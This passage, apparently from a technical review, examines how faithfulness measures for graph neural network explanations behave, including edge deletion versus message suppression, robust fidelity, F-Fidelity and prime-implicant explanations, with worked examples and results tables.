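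Without the restriction, there may be no sound rules to extract. A rule is sound if the network agrees with everything the rule derives. Suppose the account network also subtracts 0.6 for each verified account that $x$ pays. A graph can then satisfy any rule's conditions and still contain enough payments to verified accounts to bring the score below 1, so no Datalog rule for suspicious accounts is sound. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) gives a way to identify outputs with this problem in R-GCNs, a popular type of GNN for knowledge graphs. It also reports a trade-off between accuracy and the number of sound rules when training encourages R-GCNs to learn such rules.

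*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) extends rule extraction to GNNs that predict links by scoring pairs of nodes. It counts sound rules by checking every possible rule with up to two conditions in its body. This is feasible because adding facts to a monotonic model's input cannot remove a prediction. If the model predicts the head from the facts in the body alone, the only other cases to check are those where different variables stand for the same entity.

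Its monotonic models with max aggregation had F1 scores from about 65% to 96%, depending on the data and the scoring function. One model with 96% accuracy had about 6,500 sound rules, while another with 53% accuracy had more than 170,000. The less accurate model had 100% recall and 52% precision, so it accepted nearly every candidate fact, true or false. Every rule is sound for a model that accepts everything, so a sound rule can be faithful to the model and still be false about the world.

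## What happens to the model when an edge is removed?

Removing an edge can change a GNN's output without retraining, whereas an embedding model has to be retrained first. Much of the evidence about GNN explainers comes from removing edges, but this evidence is hard to interpret because there is more than one way to remove an edge, and different ways can give different outputs. A graph with missing edges may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the output for it may reveal little about how the model handles ordinary graphs.

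### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

Suppose a node's three neighbours send it the messages 6, 3 and 3, and a GNN layer takes their mean, which is 4. If the first two edges are deleted from the graph, only one neighbour is left and the mean is 3. If the edges stay but their messages are set to zero, the mean is 1, because the layer still divides by three.

Suppose also that the model returns a positive answer whenever the mean is at least 2. Deleting the two edges keeps the answer positive, but setting their messages to zero turns it negative. The same explanation of the same prediction would have a Fid+ of 0 in the first test and 1 in the second.

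Di Mauro and colleagues call these interventions structural deletion and message suppression. Structural deletion removes the edge and recomputes everything that depends on the graph's connections, including neighbour counts and attention weights. Message suppression blocks the message sent along the edge but still counts the edge when the network computes those quantities.

In a GCN, the difference comes from the weights on messages. Suppose every node in the bow tie sends a message of 1 to each neighbour and to itself. At x, the messages from a, b and c each have a weight of 0.26, the message from d has 0.22 because d has an extra neighbour, and x's own message has 0.20, so the weighted sum is 1.20. Suppressing the message from a to x lowers the sum by that message's weight, 0.26. Deleting the edge xa lowers it by only 0.12, because x then has one fewer neighbour and the GCN gives more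 weight to each remaining message.

The right intervention depends on the question. An investigator who wants to know what a model would have predicted if a payment had never happened should delete the edge, because the account would then have had one fewer payment. A developer who wants to know how much the information about one neighbour contributed should suppress its message and leave the rest of the computation unchanged.

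### When the two interventions agree

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two interventions always give the same output if every layer meets two conditions.

- Adding a message of zero never changes the combined result. A sum meets this condition, but a mean does not, because the zero still counts in the denominator.
- Removing an edge never changes the weights on the remaining messages.

The final prediction must also depend only on the nodes' final representations. The proof goes layer by layer. Both computations start from the same node features, so the surviving edges carry the same messages. These messages have the same weights in both cases, and the zeros add nothing, so every node gets the same new representation. The same argument applies to each later layer.

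A GIN meets both conditions because it sums its messages with a weight of 1 each. A GCN also uses a sum, but it fails because its weights depend on how many neighbours each node has. GATv2, a later version of the GAT, fails for a similar reason, because deleting one neighbour increases the attention weights of the others. With equal attention to three neighbours, the messages 6, 3 and 3 again give 4 before the removal, 3 after deletion and 1 after suppression.

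For a layer that sums its messages, the gap between the two interventions at node $v$ in the first layer is

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u}\big(c'_{uv} - c_{uv}\big)\,m_{uv},$$

where the sum covers only the neighbours whose edges survive, $m_{uv}$ is the message from $u$, and $c_{uv}$ and $c'_{uv}$ are its weights before and after deletion. The removed edges contribute nothing to the gap. In the GCN example, the gap of 0.14 comes entirely from messages that nobody removed. A large change in the weights does not guarantee a large gap, since messages of 1 and −1 cancel if their weights rise by the same amount.

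Di Mauro and colleagues checked the theory by trying every possible removal on a small graph with untrained networks. They recorded the largest difference in a logit between the two interventions. A logit is a label's score before the model converts scores to probabilities.

| Layer | Zeros change nothing | Weights stay fixed | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE with a sum | yes | yes | 0.000 |
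| GraphSAGE with a mean | no | yes | 0.410 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |

The two versions of GraphSAGE, another GNN architecture, had the same learned parameters and differed only in how they combined messages, so the gap of 0.410 is due entirely to taking the mean. The conditions are sufficient for the interventions to agree, but not necessary. The interventions also agree if a layer multiplies each message by the current number of neighbours before taking the mean, because the multiplication cancels the division in the mean.

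### Testing each ranking in both ways

An explainer also removes or weakens edges while it computes its scores, so the choice of intervention arises twice. Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether the two choices affect each other. They used Integrated Gradients, which puts a gate on each edge, gradually opens all the gates from 0 to 1, and adds up each gate's effect on the output along the way. Placing the gates before the network computes its degrees or attention weights ranks edges based on structural deletion, while placing them on the messages afterwards ranks edges based on suppression.

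They then removed the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of the edges in each ranking, using both interventions, and measured how far the logit of the predicted label fell. The score of a ranking is the area under this curve. Let $F_{SM}$ be the score of the structural ranking in a test that suppresses messages, and define the other three combinations in the same way. Two differences then compare the rankings:

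$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}.$$

$C_S$ is positive if the structural ranking does better in the edge-deletion test, and $C_M$ is positive if the suppression ranking does better in the message-suppression test. Their sum, $D$, is the interaction. It is zero if the structural ranking's lead or deficit is the same in both tests.

The experiment covered nine graph-classification datasets, with 40 trained models for each combination of dataset and architecture (ten random seeds at each of four depths). The nine GIN combinations served as controls, and in each the two tests agreed to within 0.00001, as the theory predicts. Eleven of the GCN and GATv2 combinations had classifiers good enough to analyse. The interaction was positive in 10 of these, and in nine each ranking scored better under the intervention used to build it.

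| Data and architecture | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

A ranking predictably does better on the question it was built for, so the size of the effect matters more. The area covers removals from 0 to 50%, so a $C_S$ of 1.491 means an average logit difference of about 3. With two labels, a change of 3 in one logit can move a probability from 50% to 95%. A benchmark that uses only one intervention could therefore favour an explainer simply because the explainer uses the same intervention.

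The exceptions are the last two rows of the table, Synth-Dist and BA-2Motifs, where the suppression ranking did better in both tests. In Synth-Dist, the label depends on the distance between two planted motifs. On BA-2Motifs, however, the interaction changed with depth, from 0.43 for two layers to −0.92 for four, and the confidence interval for the average includes zero.

The results also depend on which output the test measures. On SPMotif, another synthetic dataset, the interaction was clear for the logit but not for the probability. The reverse was true for BA-2Motifs.

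The evidence from GNNExplainer is weaker. The version in PyTorch Geometric, a software library, applies its mask to messages after the network has computed their weights. When Di Mauro and colleagues tested its rankings under both interventions, the logit scores differed clearly in seven of the 11 combinations. Suppression scored higher in five of these and deletion in two. They also built a version that applies the mask earlier, to the graph's structure. Each version did better under its own intervention in only four combinations, and on BA-MultiShapes each did worse under its own. Repeated runs of GNNExplainer on the same graph often gave only weakly correlated rankings, and a separate pilot found no sign that up to 1,600 rounds of training would fix this. The differences between the two versions may therefore be partly noise.

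### Removing one direction or both

A GNN treats an undirected edge as two directed ones, so an explainer can score the message from a to x separately from the message from x to a. The main experiment ranked and removed each direction on its own. Removing only one direction leaves a half-edge, which never occurs in an undirected graph such as a molecule.

Di Mauro and colleagues repeated the Integrated Gradients test with whole edges, adding the scores of the two directions and removing both together. Each ranking then did better under its own intervention in all 11 combinations, up from nine. The interaction for BA-2Motifs changed from −0.263 to 0.332, and its confidence interval no longer included zero. Whole edges seem better for molecules and other undirected graphs, because a chemist can't remove only one direction of a bond. If the edges are payments, direction is meaningful, so each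 direction should have its own score.

Di Mauro and colleagues do not claim that a larger fall in the logit means a better explanation, or that their results rank the explainers. All nine datasets are for graph classification, and the three GATv2 combinations use only molecular data, so the results may differ for node classification or for attention networks on other data. They chose the logit as the main output and added datasets after discarding an earlier run, and they acknowledge that the study was therefore not fully preregistered. They recommend reporting fidelity scores with the intervention, the output, the label and whether the test removes one direction of an edge or the whole edge. If the question does not determine which intervention to use, they recommend testing both.

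### Graphs unlike the training data

A GIN avoids the ambiguity between deletion and suppression but not the second difficulty. Training makes a model accurate on graphs like those in its training data, but it doesn't determine how the model should respond to very different graphs, which are called out-of-distribution. Zheng and colleagues, who proposed robust fidelity, give the example of MUTAG, where the expected explanation is a nitro group with only two edges. Computing Fid- requires giving the model this fragment alone, although it was trained on complete molecules with about 30 bonds.

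This can distort both measures. For example, suppose a model returns positive if a graph contains a triangle and has at least ten edges. Every training graph has at least ten edges, so the size condition never affected a prediction during training. The input has 20 edges and a single triangle. One explanation marks the triangle, and another marks 12 edges outside it.

| Explanation | Fid+ | Fid- | Robust Fid+ | Robust Fid- |
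|---|---|---|---|---|
| The triangle | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 12 other edges | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |

Fid+ and Fid- do not distinguish the two explanations. Deleting the 12 irrelevant edges leaves only eight, and the answer turns negative because the graph is too small. Keeping only the triangle also makes the graph too small, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible Fid-.

The model does return negative for a triangle on its own, so by the strict definition the triangle is not sufficient. But someone who asks why the model called a 20-edge graph positive probably wants to know what distinguished it from other graphs of ordinary size. Removing many edges changes both the evidence in the graph and how unusual the graph is, and the change in output doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

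### Removing only a few edges

Robust fidelity, shown in the last two columns of the table, deletes a small random part of the explanation or of its complement and averages the change in output over many draws. The model stays the same. In the example, each edge has a 10% chance of being deleted. If the explanation is the triangle, it breaks with probability $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.27$, which is its robust Fid+. Deleting a tenth of the other edges almost never leaves the graph with fewer than ten edges, so the triangle's robust Fid- is practically zero.

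The theoretical case for small removals rests on an assumption about how accuracy declines. If a graph differs from the nearest typical graph by $d$ edges, Zheng and colleagues assume that the model agrees with the best possible classifier with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{d+1}\right)^{\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, this is 50% for a graph three edges away and 20% for one 24 edges away. For small removals in large graphs, explainers that find the right motif more often provably get better robust fidelity scores. The proof covers only explainers that return either the whole motif or nothing, so it doesn't show that the measure can rank two partly correct explanations.

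Their experiments did include partly correct explanations. They made these by removing some edges from the planted motif and adding some irrelevant ones, so they knew which explanations were worse. They calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the number of edges by which an explanation differed from the motif. For Fid+ the ideal correlation is −1, because a worse explanation should get a lower score.

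| Data | Fid+, GCN | Robust Fid+, GCN | Fid+, GIN | Robust Fid+, GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | 0.200 | −1.000 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | −0.838 | −1.000 |
| MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

Robust Fid+ ordered the explanations almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases, while ordinary Fid+ was close to useless in several. On Tree-Grid with a GIN, both measures gave exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalises poorly on that dataset. Alternatively, this GIN may not have relied on the planted grid, in which case a faithfulness measure should not score explanations higher for resembling it.

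Robust fidelity still tests the original model, but it measures only the effect of small removals. In the bow tie, marking both triangles gives a Fid+ of 1. With a 10% chance of deleting each edge, the robust version gives only 0.07, because the answer changes only if both triangles break in the same draw. Small removals therefore rarely reveal redundant evidence. Robust fidelity takes moderately more computation than Fid+, since Zheng and colleagues used 50 random draws where Fid+ needs one altered graph, but it requires no training.

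### Training the model on incomplete inputs

Another way to make altered graphs less unusual to the model is to train it on them. ROAR, a method that Hooker and colleagues introduced for images in 2019, removes the features that an explainer ranks as important, retrains the model and measures its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the explainer identified important features. GInX-Eval applies this approach to graphs by removing edges and fine-tuning the model (continuing its training instead of starting again).

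After retraining, however, the test measures a property of the data rather than of the original model. Suppose every mutagen in a dataset contains two groups of atoms, A and B, and the original model uses only A. An explainer that correctly marks A would score badly, because a model retrained without A can learn to use B and stay just as accurate. The result shows only that the labels can be predicted from the rest of the molecule.

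*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem with ROAR: the pattern of removals can leak information about the label. For example, if an explainer removes five edges from each mutagen and two from every other molecule, a retrained model might learn to recognise mutagens by the missing edges. Its accuracy would then stay high even if the original model had relied on those edges for its predictions. ROAR also needs a separately trained model for each explainer, and an outside auditor usually cannot retrain the model at all.

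F-Fidelity, by much the same team as robust fidelity, avoids the leak by choosing the training removals at random.

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share of the input.
2. Run the explainer on the original model.
3. Remove a random part of the explanation, or of its complement, and record whether the copy still gives the correct label. Never remove more than the limit used in step 1.
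4. Repeat step 3 and average the results.

The limit matters when an explanation is large. Suppose an explanation marks 40 of a graph's 100 edges, and the test is set to remove half of the marked edges. That would be 20 edges, but if the copy was fine-tuned only on graphs with up to 10 edges missing, F-Fidelity removes 10. Robust fidelity has no such limit, so removing a fixed fraction of a large explanation can still produce an unusual graph. F-Fidelity also uses the same fine-tuned copy for every explainer in a comparison, so it needs much less computation than ROAR.

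The limit also penalises explanations that are too large, because more of the removed edges are then irrelevant. Zheng and colleagues prove that the necessity score rises as the explanation grows to include the most important elements and falls once the explanation is well past that size, so the score's peak can indicate the right size. They assume that the explainer ranks elements by their Shapley values, and that the model's accuracy depends only on how many elements of each level of importance remain. The bow tie violates the second assumption, because its six triangle edges are equally important but three of them are enough only if they belong to the same triangle.

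To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from established methods and added increasing amounts of noise, so they knew the correct order. The main experiments used images, time series and text instead of graphs. In one test on images, the rank correlation between the necessity score and the correct order, which should be −1, was 0.81 for ordinary fidelity, 0.99 for ROAR, 0.20 for robust fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. ROAR therefore almost always ranked the noisier explanations higher. The design assumes that the initial explanation is good, because noise cannot make a random explanation worse.

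On a set of film reviews, ordinary fidelity ranked the explanations almost perfectly, apparently because the text model was not very sensitive to missing words. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest checking how much a model's accuracy falls when random parts of its inputs are missing. If accuracy hardly falls, the simpler measures are good enough. This check takes little compute and uses the original model.

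F-Fidelity does not test the original model, because both outputs it compares come from the fine-tuned copy. Fine-tuning on incomplete inputs rewards a model for using several pieces of evidence in case one is missing. If the original model used only group A and the copy learned to use both A and B, a faithful explanation of the original would look less necessary than it is. Comparing the two models' predictions on complete graphs would not rule this out, because they could agree on every label while using different evidence.

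### Looking for changes that break the explanation

According to Zheng and colleagues, OAR, which Fang and colleagues proposed in 2023, evaluates an explanation subgraph by its adversarial robustness. Adversarial tests search for changes that alter the prediction instead of drawing changes at random, so they can find a rare but damaging change that random draws would miss. If the search leaves the model's parameters unchanged, the result is still about the original model.

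The most damaging change may exploit the model's behaviour on unusual graphs. One remedy is to give less weight to altered graphs that are less like the training data. This also leaves the model unchanged, but the score then depends on the measure of likeness. Zheng and colleagues avoided adversarial methods for their own measure because the results can depend on random starting values, and they wanted a stable, ideally deterministic evaluation.

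### Replacing messages with noise

Unusual inputs cause problems for explainers as well as for measures, because mask methods also rely on the model's output for altered graphs. In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to masking itself. A mask weight of 0.5 halves a message's length and so reduces its squared length to a quarter. Because this happens in every layer, the signals in the network become much weaker than they were in training.

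NICE is an explainer, not a measure, and it mixes each message $m$ with noise instead of shrinking it:

$$\tilde m = \sqrt{\rho}\; m + \sqrt{1 - \rho}\;\epsilon.$$

Here $\rho$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is a vector with a random direction and the same length as $m$. Suppose $m$ is (3, 4), which has length 5. A mask with a weight of 0.25 shrinks it to (0.75, 1), which has length 1.25. With the same weight, NICE halves $m$ and adds a random vector of length 4.33. The average squared length of the result is still 25, although little of the original information remains.

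The explainer searches for small weights that preserve the prediction across 16 random draws of noise. It then raises the weights from zero to these values in 16 steps and scores each edge by how much it helps restore the prediction. The model's parameters never change, but each explanation takes about 256 noisy runs.

Luo and colleagues compared the two kinds of alteration, masking and noise. They left either the annotated pattern or an equally large random set of edges intact and altered the messages on all other edges. The table shows how far the log-probability of the predicted label fell.

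| Data | Masking, pattern intact | Masking, random set intact | Noise, pattern intact | Noise, random set intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Benzene | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

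*NICE* reports in its main text that noise reduced the harm to the prediction by 78.8%, but this figure matches the average for the two ring datasets alone. On the other four datasets, noise did more harm than masking in six of the eight comparisons.

An alteration that does less harm isn't necessarily better at identifying the right edges, though. A useful alteration should do more harm when a random set of edges is left intact than when the annotated pattern is. By this standard, noise did better than masking on four of the six datasets, equally well on Rings-Count and worse on Rings-Max. On Mutagenicity and Benzene, both did more harm with the pattern intact than with a random set intact. The differences are mostly small compared with the variation between graphs, and the comparison assumes that the model relies on the annotated pattern.

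A random replacement message can have the same length as the original and still be atypical. Messages that come from a ReLU contain no negative numbers, but a random vector usually does. For some models, the explanation should also capture how removing an edge shrinks the sum of the messages. A GIN that counts neighbours uses the size of this sum as evidence, so removing a neighbour ought to reduce it.

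Luo and colleagues say they do not regard noise as an approximation to deleting an edge. Their scores describe how much an edge's message helps restore the prediction when the other messages are noisy. An investigator who wants to know what the model would predict without a payment still has to delete it and rerun the model.

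## Do faithfulness scores agree, and is a perfect score informative?

Two tests that alter edges in the same way can still disagree if they alter different edges. Suppose an explanation of the bow tie marks only the edges xa and ab. A sufficiency test that deletes one of the other five edges at a time always leaves at least one triangle, so the answer never changes and the explanation gets a perfect score. A test that deletes all five at once leaves no triangle, so the same explanation gets the worst possible score.

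Azzolin and colleagues, whose template covers most of the common measures, prove that the scores from two such tests can differ by as much as the scale allows. One permitted graph that contains the explanation but receives a different output is enough to cause this. A test that never samples that graph can return a perfect score, while one that always samples it returns a very bad score. Only strictly sufficient explanations avoid this problem, because no such graph exists for them. Necessity scores can differ just as much if some changes to the explanation alter the output and others don't.

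The choice of divergence usually matters less than the choice of which edges a test may alter. The KL divergence and the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between the label probabilities) are both zero only when two outputs are identical, so both give a perfect score to the same explanations. For other explanations, a standard inequality limits how large the L1 distance can be for a given KL divergence. If the KL divergence is 0.02, for example, the L1 distance is at most 0.2. There is no similar limit on how much a score can change when a test may alter different edges.

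### Models that change places

To see whether this matters in practice, Azzolin and colleagues ranked three GNNs (LECI, GSAT and CIGA) that select their own explanation subgraphs. Each graph in their dataset, Motif2, consists of a base, such as a tree or a ladder, and one of three motifs, which determines the label. One test only deleted random edges from the complement, while the other could also replace the whole complement with one from another graph. They ran both tests on graphs with familiar bases and on graphs with a kind of base absent from the training data. In the table, a score of 100 would mean that the output never changed.

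| Model | Familiar bases, replacement allowed | Familiar bases, deletion only | New bases, replacement allowed | New bases, deletion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 (1st) | 82 (2nd) | 83 (2nd) | 88 (1st) |
| GSAT | 78 (2nd) | 84 (1st) | 76 (3rd) | 79 (3rd) |
| CIGA | 65 (3rd) | 73 (3rd) | 85 (1st) | 86 (2nd) |

The ranking is different in every column. The changes at the top are weak evidence because they depend on gaps of 2 or 3 points, while the reported spreads over five training runs are between 1 and 9 points. CIGA's rise from last place to first or second is much larger, but the measure isn't the only thing that changed. The replacements come from a different set of graphs, and those graphs are also the ones being explained.

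On two further datasets, switching between the two tests did not change the ranking of the models. But across all three datasets, the test that only deleted edges gave the higher score in all 18 comparisons, by 1 to 15 points. The largest gap was for CIGA, which scored 70 on that test and 55 on the other with the same data. A reader who found these two scores in different papers could easily mistake the gap for a difference between models.

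A bank that has to certify its own explanations could also choose a lenient test. Azzolin and colleagues therefore argue that providers must disclose the divergence and the permitted changes behind a score. Disclosure would make scores comparable but wouldn't improve the measures themselves. In their 2026 work on explanations that do not explain, Azzolin and colleagues report that most faithfulness metrics can fail to flag explanations unrelated to how the model infers its labels.

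### Irrelevant edges that cost nothing

Necessity scores have a more specific fault, which is that adding irrelevant edges to an explanation often doesn't lower them. Azzolin and colleagues illustrate this with a line of nodes,

$$u_1 \leftarrow u_2 \leftarrow \cdots \leftarrow u_n,$$

and a GNN with one layer that labels $u_1$. Only the message from $u_2$ can reach $u_1$ in one layer, so the edge between them is the only relevant one. Compare an explanation that marks just this edge with one that marks the whole line. With either explanation removed, the GNN has nothing but $u_1$'s own features, so Fid+ is the same for both, even if the line has a thousand nodes. PN has the same problem when every relevance score is 0 or 1.

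Robust Fid+ has this fault too. If it deletes each marked edge with probability $q$, and $r$ of the marked edges are relevant, it deletes at least one relevant edge with probability $1 - (1-q)^r$, however many irrelevant edges are marked. On the line, with $q = 0.3$, this probability is 0.3 for both explanations.

The repair is to delete a fixed number of edges, $b$, which the test picks at random from the explanation. With $|R|$ for the number of marked edges, the probability of deleting at least one relevant edge becomes

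$$1 - \binom{|R| - r}{b} \Big/ \binom{|R|}{b}.$$

Irrelevant edges now use up some of the deletions. With $b = 1$, the test always deletes the relevant edge of the line if the explanation marks nothing else, but only one time in ten if the explanation marks ten edges.

In the bow tie, the repaired score can separate the two triangles from an explanation that also includes dp.

| Edges deleted | Both triangles | Both triangles and dp |
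|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.94 |
| All (Fid+) | 1 | 1 |

With a 10% chance of deletion, Robust Fid+ is 0.07 for both explanations, and a budget of one edge doesn't distinguish them either. A budget therefore has to be large enough to break redundant evidence and small enough to leave some of the explanation in place. In their main experiments, Azzolin and colleagues used a budget of 5% of the edges in an average graph. That is one or two edges for molecules with about 30 bonds, so their score would often miss redundancy.

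The budget also can't depend on the explanation. If the test deleted a tenth of the marked edges, it would hit a single relevant edge with probability 0.1 whether the explanation had 10 edges or 100, which brings back the original fault. A budget that depends on the input graph causes another problem. Suppose an explanation has two edges, one of them relevant, and the test deletes 10% of the graph's edge count. In a graph with 10 edges, it deletes one of the two and hits the relevant edge half the time. In a graph with 20 edges, it deletes both, so the score doubles because of edges outside the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues avoid both problems by basing the budget on the average graph size in the dataset.

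They compared the two measures on GSAT's explanations for Motif2, keeping either the 30% or the 90% of edges with the highest scores.

| Measure (higher is better) | 30% of edges kept | 90% of edges kept |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Fid+ | 18 | 21 |
| Fixed budget | 54 | 34 |

Robust Fid+ slightly favours the explanation that covers nearly the whole graph over the smaller one, while the repaired score clearly penalises it. The size of the penalty depends on the budget, which was 30% of the average graph in this comparison. For a graph of average size, the test therefore deleted all of the smaller explanation but only a third of the larger one. With budgets between 3% and 10%, the repaired score still tended to fall as explanations grew, both on Motif2 and on a set of molecules, so the result doesn't depend on that one setting.

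### When only the whole graph is faithful

An explanation with a perfect faithfulness score can contain no information about what the model learned, so better measures don't guarantee better explanations. This happens with injective GNNs, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Azzolin and colleagues prove that for an injective GNN with two labels, the only strictly faithful explanation is the full computation graph. When the GNN labels a whole graph, the computation graph is the entire input.

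1. If an explanation omits part of the computation graph, altering that part changes the output, because the GNN is injective. The explanation is therefore not sufficient.
2. If an explanation covers the whole computation graph, nothing outside it can affect the output, so it is sufficient.
3. Every deletion inside the computation graph changes the output, and no deletion outside it does. An explanation that is also strictly necessary therefore contains the computation graph and nothing more.

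(One detail needs care for node labels. An edge between two nodes at the outer limit of the computation graph usually has no effect, because its message would need another layer to arrive.)

This argument does not use the learned weights. Suppose one GNN predicts whether molecules are toxic and another predicts whether they dissolve in water. If both are injective, they have the same strictly faithful explanation for any given molecule, namely the whole molecule.

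How much this matters depends on the theorem's assumptions. Under the theorem, any change in the label probabilities is enough to make an edge relevant, even a shift from 0.9731 to 0.9730. The theorem does not hold for measures that count only changes of label. It also assumes that parts of the graph can be deleted but not added and, for node labels, that messages travel only between neighbours.

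Injectivity is the most demanding assumption. No message-passing network separates every pair of graphs, as the two triangles and the ring of six nodes showed. But the argument only needs the network to respond to deletions. Deleting an edge changes the neighbour counts of two nodes, which a GIN can detect because it sums its messages. Trained networks also discard information, however, for example when a ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and Azzolin and colleagues mention recent doubts about whether training can produce an injective GNN. The theorem is best read as describing a limit. The more differences a GNN can detect, the more of the graph its strictly faithful explanation has to include.

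Azzolin and colleagues respond that one can give up strict faithfulness and look for explanations that are faithful enough and smaller than the computation graph. Take the bow tie without the edge xc, which has six edges and only the triangle xab. Suppose a model's probability for the positive label is 0.9 if the graph contains a triangle and 0.1 if it doesn't, plus 0.001 for each edge. Its output for this graph is 0.906. Deleting any edge changes the output, so only the full set of six edges is strictly faithful. But the triangle alone gets 0.903, and breaking it lowers the output by about 0.8. If we are willing to ignore a change of 0.003, we can return the triangle, which is the better explanation.

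This is the right response, and it is roughly what explainers do anyway. But it requires someone to decide how small a change can be ignored, and average scores also depend on which changes are permitted.

### Explaining only the label

Explaining only the label is another way to ignore tiny changes in probability. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) compares three targets for such explanations.

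- The smallest subgraph keeps the label when the model receives nothing else, and no subgraph with fewer elements does. Azzolin and colleagues call this a minimal explanation, and an earlier version of their paper called it a trivial one.
- A prime implicant keeps the label whichever other parts of the input are present, and no smaller part of it has this property.
- A faithful explanation scores well on both sufficiency and necessity, which in this case count only changes of label.

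The most important target in practice is the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, the training objectives of several self-explainable GNNs lead to this subgraph. They expect their findings to apply to GNNExplainer and PGExplainer too, since both search for a small subgraph with the same property.

However, two different classifiers can have identical smallest subgraphs. For example, the rules "some edge exists" and "no node is isolated" both return positive on a single triangle. Any one edge is enough under the first rule, and also under the second, because a subgraph of one edge and its two endpoints has no isolated node. When both rules return negative, the graph has no edges, and any single node is a smallest subgraph for either rule. So whenever the rules agree on the label, they have the same smallest subgraphs,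 and collecting explanations from many such graphs wouldn't help a user work out which rule the model follows.

The smallest subgraph can also identify the wrong part of the graph. Suppose a graph has three nodes and one edge, so that one node is isolated and the rule "no node is isolated" returns negative. A user would expect the isolated node as the explanation, but any node is isolated when the model receives it alone, so all three nodes are equally good smallest subgraphs.

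Both examples rely on subgraphs that leave out nodes. If a test deletes only edges and keeps every node, the rule "no node is isolated" requires at least two edges of the triangle, so the two rules no longer look the same. The problem remains in other tasks, though. In Schlichtkrull and colleagues' star task, a single black edge is enough for the answer that black is more common than blue, and it would also be enough for a classifier that only checks whether a black edge exists.

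Prime implicants distinguish the rules in both pairs. The table assumes that the star has five black edges and three blue ones.

| Input and rule | Smallest subgraphs | Prime implicants |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle, some edge exists | any one edge | any one edge |
| Triangle, no node is isolated | any one edge | any two edges |
| Star, some edge is black | any one black edge | any one black edge |
| Star, black is more common than blue | any one black edge | any four black edges |

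In the triangle, a single edge is not a prime implicant of "no node is isolated", because adding back the third node without its edges makes the answer negative. Two edges touch all three nodes, so adding back the third edge cannot change the answer. In the star, a single black edge loses its majority when one blue edge is added back, while four black edges keep theirs even when all three blue edges are added back.

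Azzolin and colleagues also prove that smallest subgraphs never carry more information than prime implicants. Any smallest subgraph, treated as an input of its own, keeps its label, and removing anything from it changes the label, so it is a prime implicant of itself. Two classifiers that share all their prime implicants over every possible graph therefore share all their smallest subgraphs, but the reverse doesn't hold.

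### When the smallest subgraph is enough

The two targets often coincide. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if a rule requires only that certain nodes exist and are connected in a certain way, every smallest subgraph for a positive answer is a prime implicant, because adding the rest of the graph can't remove the required nodes and edges. The triangle rule has this form, so xab and xcd are both the smallest subgraphs and the prime implicants of the bow tie. Listing both expresses "xab or xcd". The targets sometimes coincide for other kinds of rules too. For example, under the rule "exactly one node is red", both targets are the red node.

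The proof assumes that adding parts of the graph doesn't disturb the required pattern. This can fail if the rule requires an edge to be absent and an explainer can remove edges individually. For example, suppose a rule is positive when some node has two neighbours that are not linked to each other. The bow tie satisfies this rule because x is linked to both a and c, which are not linked to each other. The edges xa and ab also satisfy it on their own. But adding bx back completes a triangle and makes the answer negative, so the pair is a smallest subgraph but not a prime implicant.

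Many practical tasks, such as finding toxic groups of atoms in molecules, depend on whether a motif is present, so the result supports methods that look for small subgraphs. But the theorem applies to the rule the classifier follows, which may not be the rule that determines the labels. It also covers only positive answers. For a graph without triangles, the best explanation of the negative answer under either target is essentially empty.

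### Why the stronger targets are costly

Azzolin and colleagues show that an explanation has perfect sufficiency exactly when it contains a prime implicant, and nonzero necessity exactly when it overlaps every prime implicant. In the bow tie, xab contains a prime implicant but shares no edge with xcd, so its necessity is zero. The necessity result assumes that the test sometimes deletes every marked edge, which is impossible under a small fixed budget.

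The requirement to overlap with every prime implicant can make faithful explanations very large. For the rule "some edge exists", each edge is a prime implicant by itself, so any explanation that omits an edge has a necessity of zero, and the whole graph has the best faithfulness score. The whole graph also scores best for an injective GNN, but that is because the GNN's output depends on every edge, whereas any single edge is enough to satisfy the rule.

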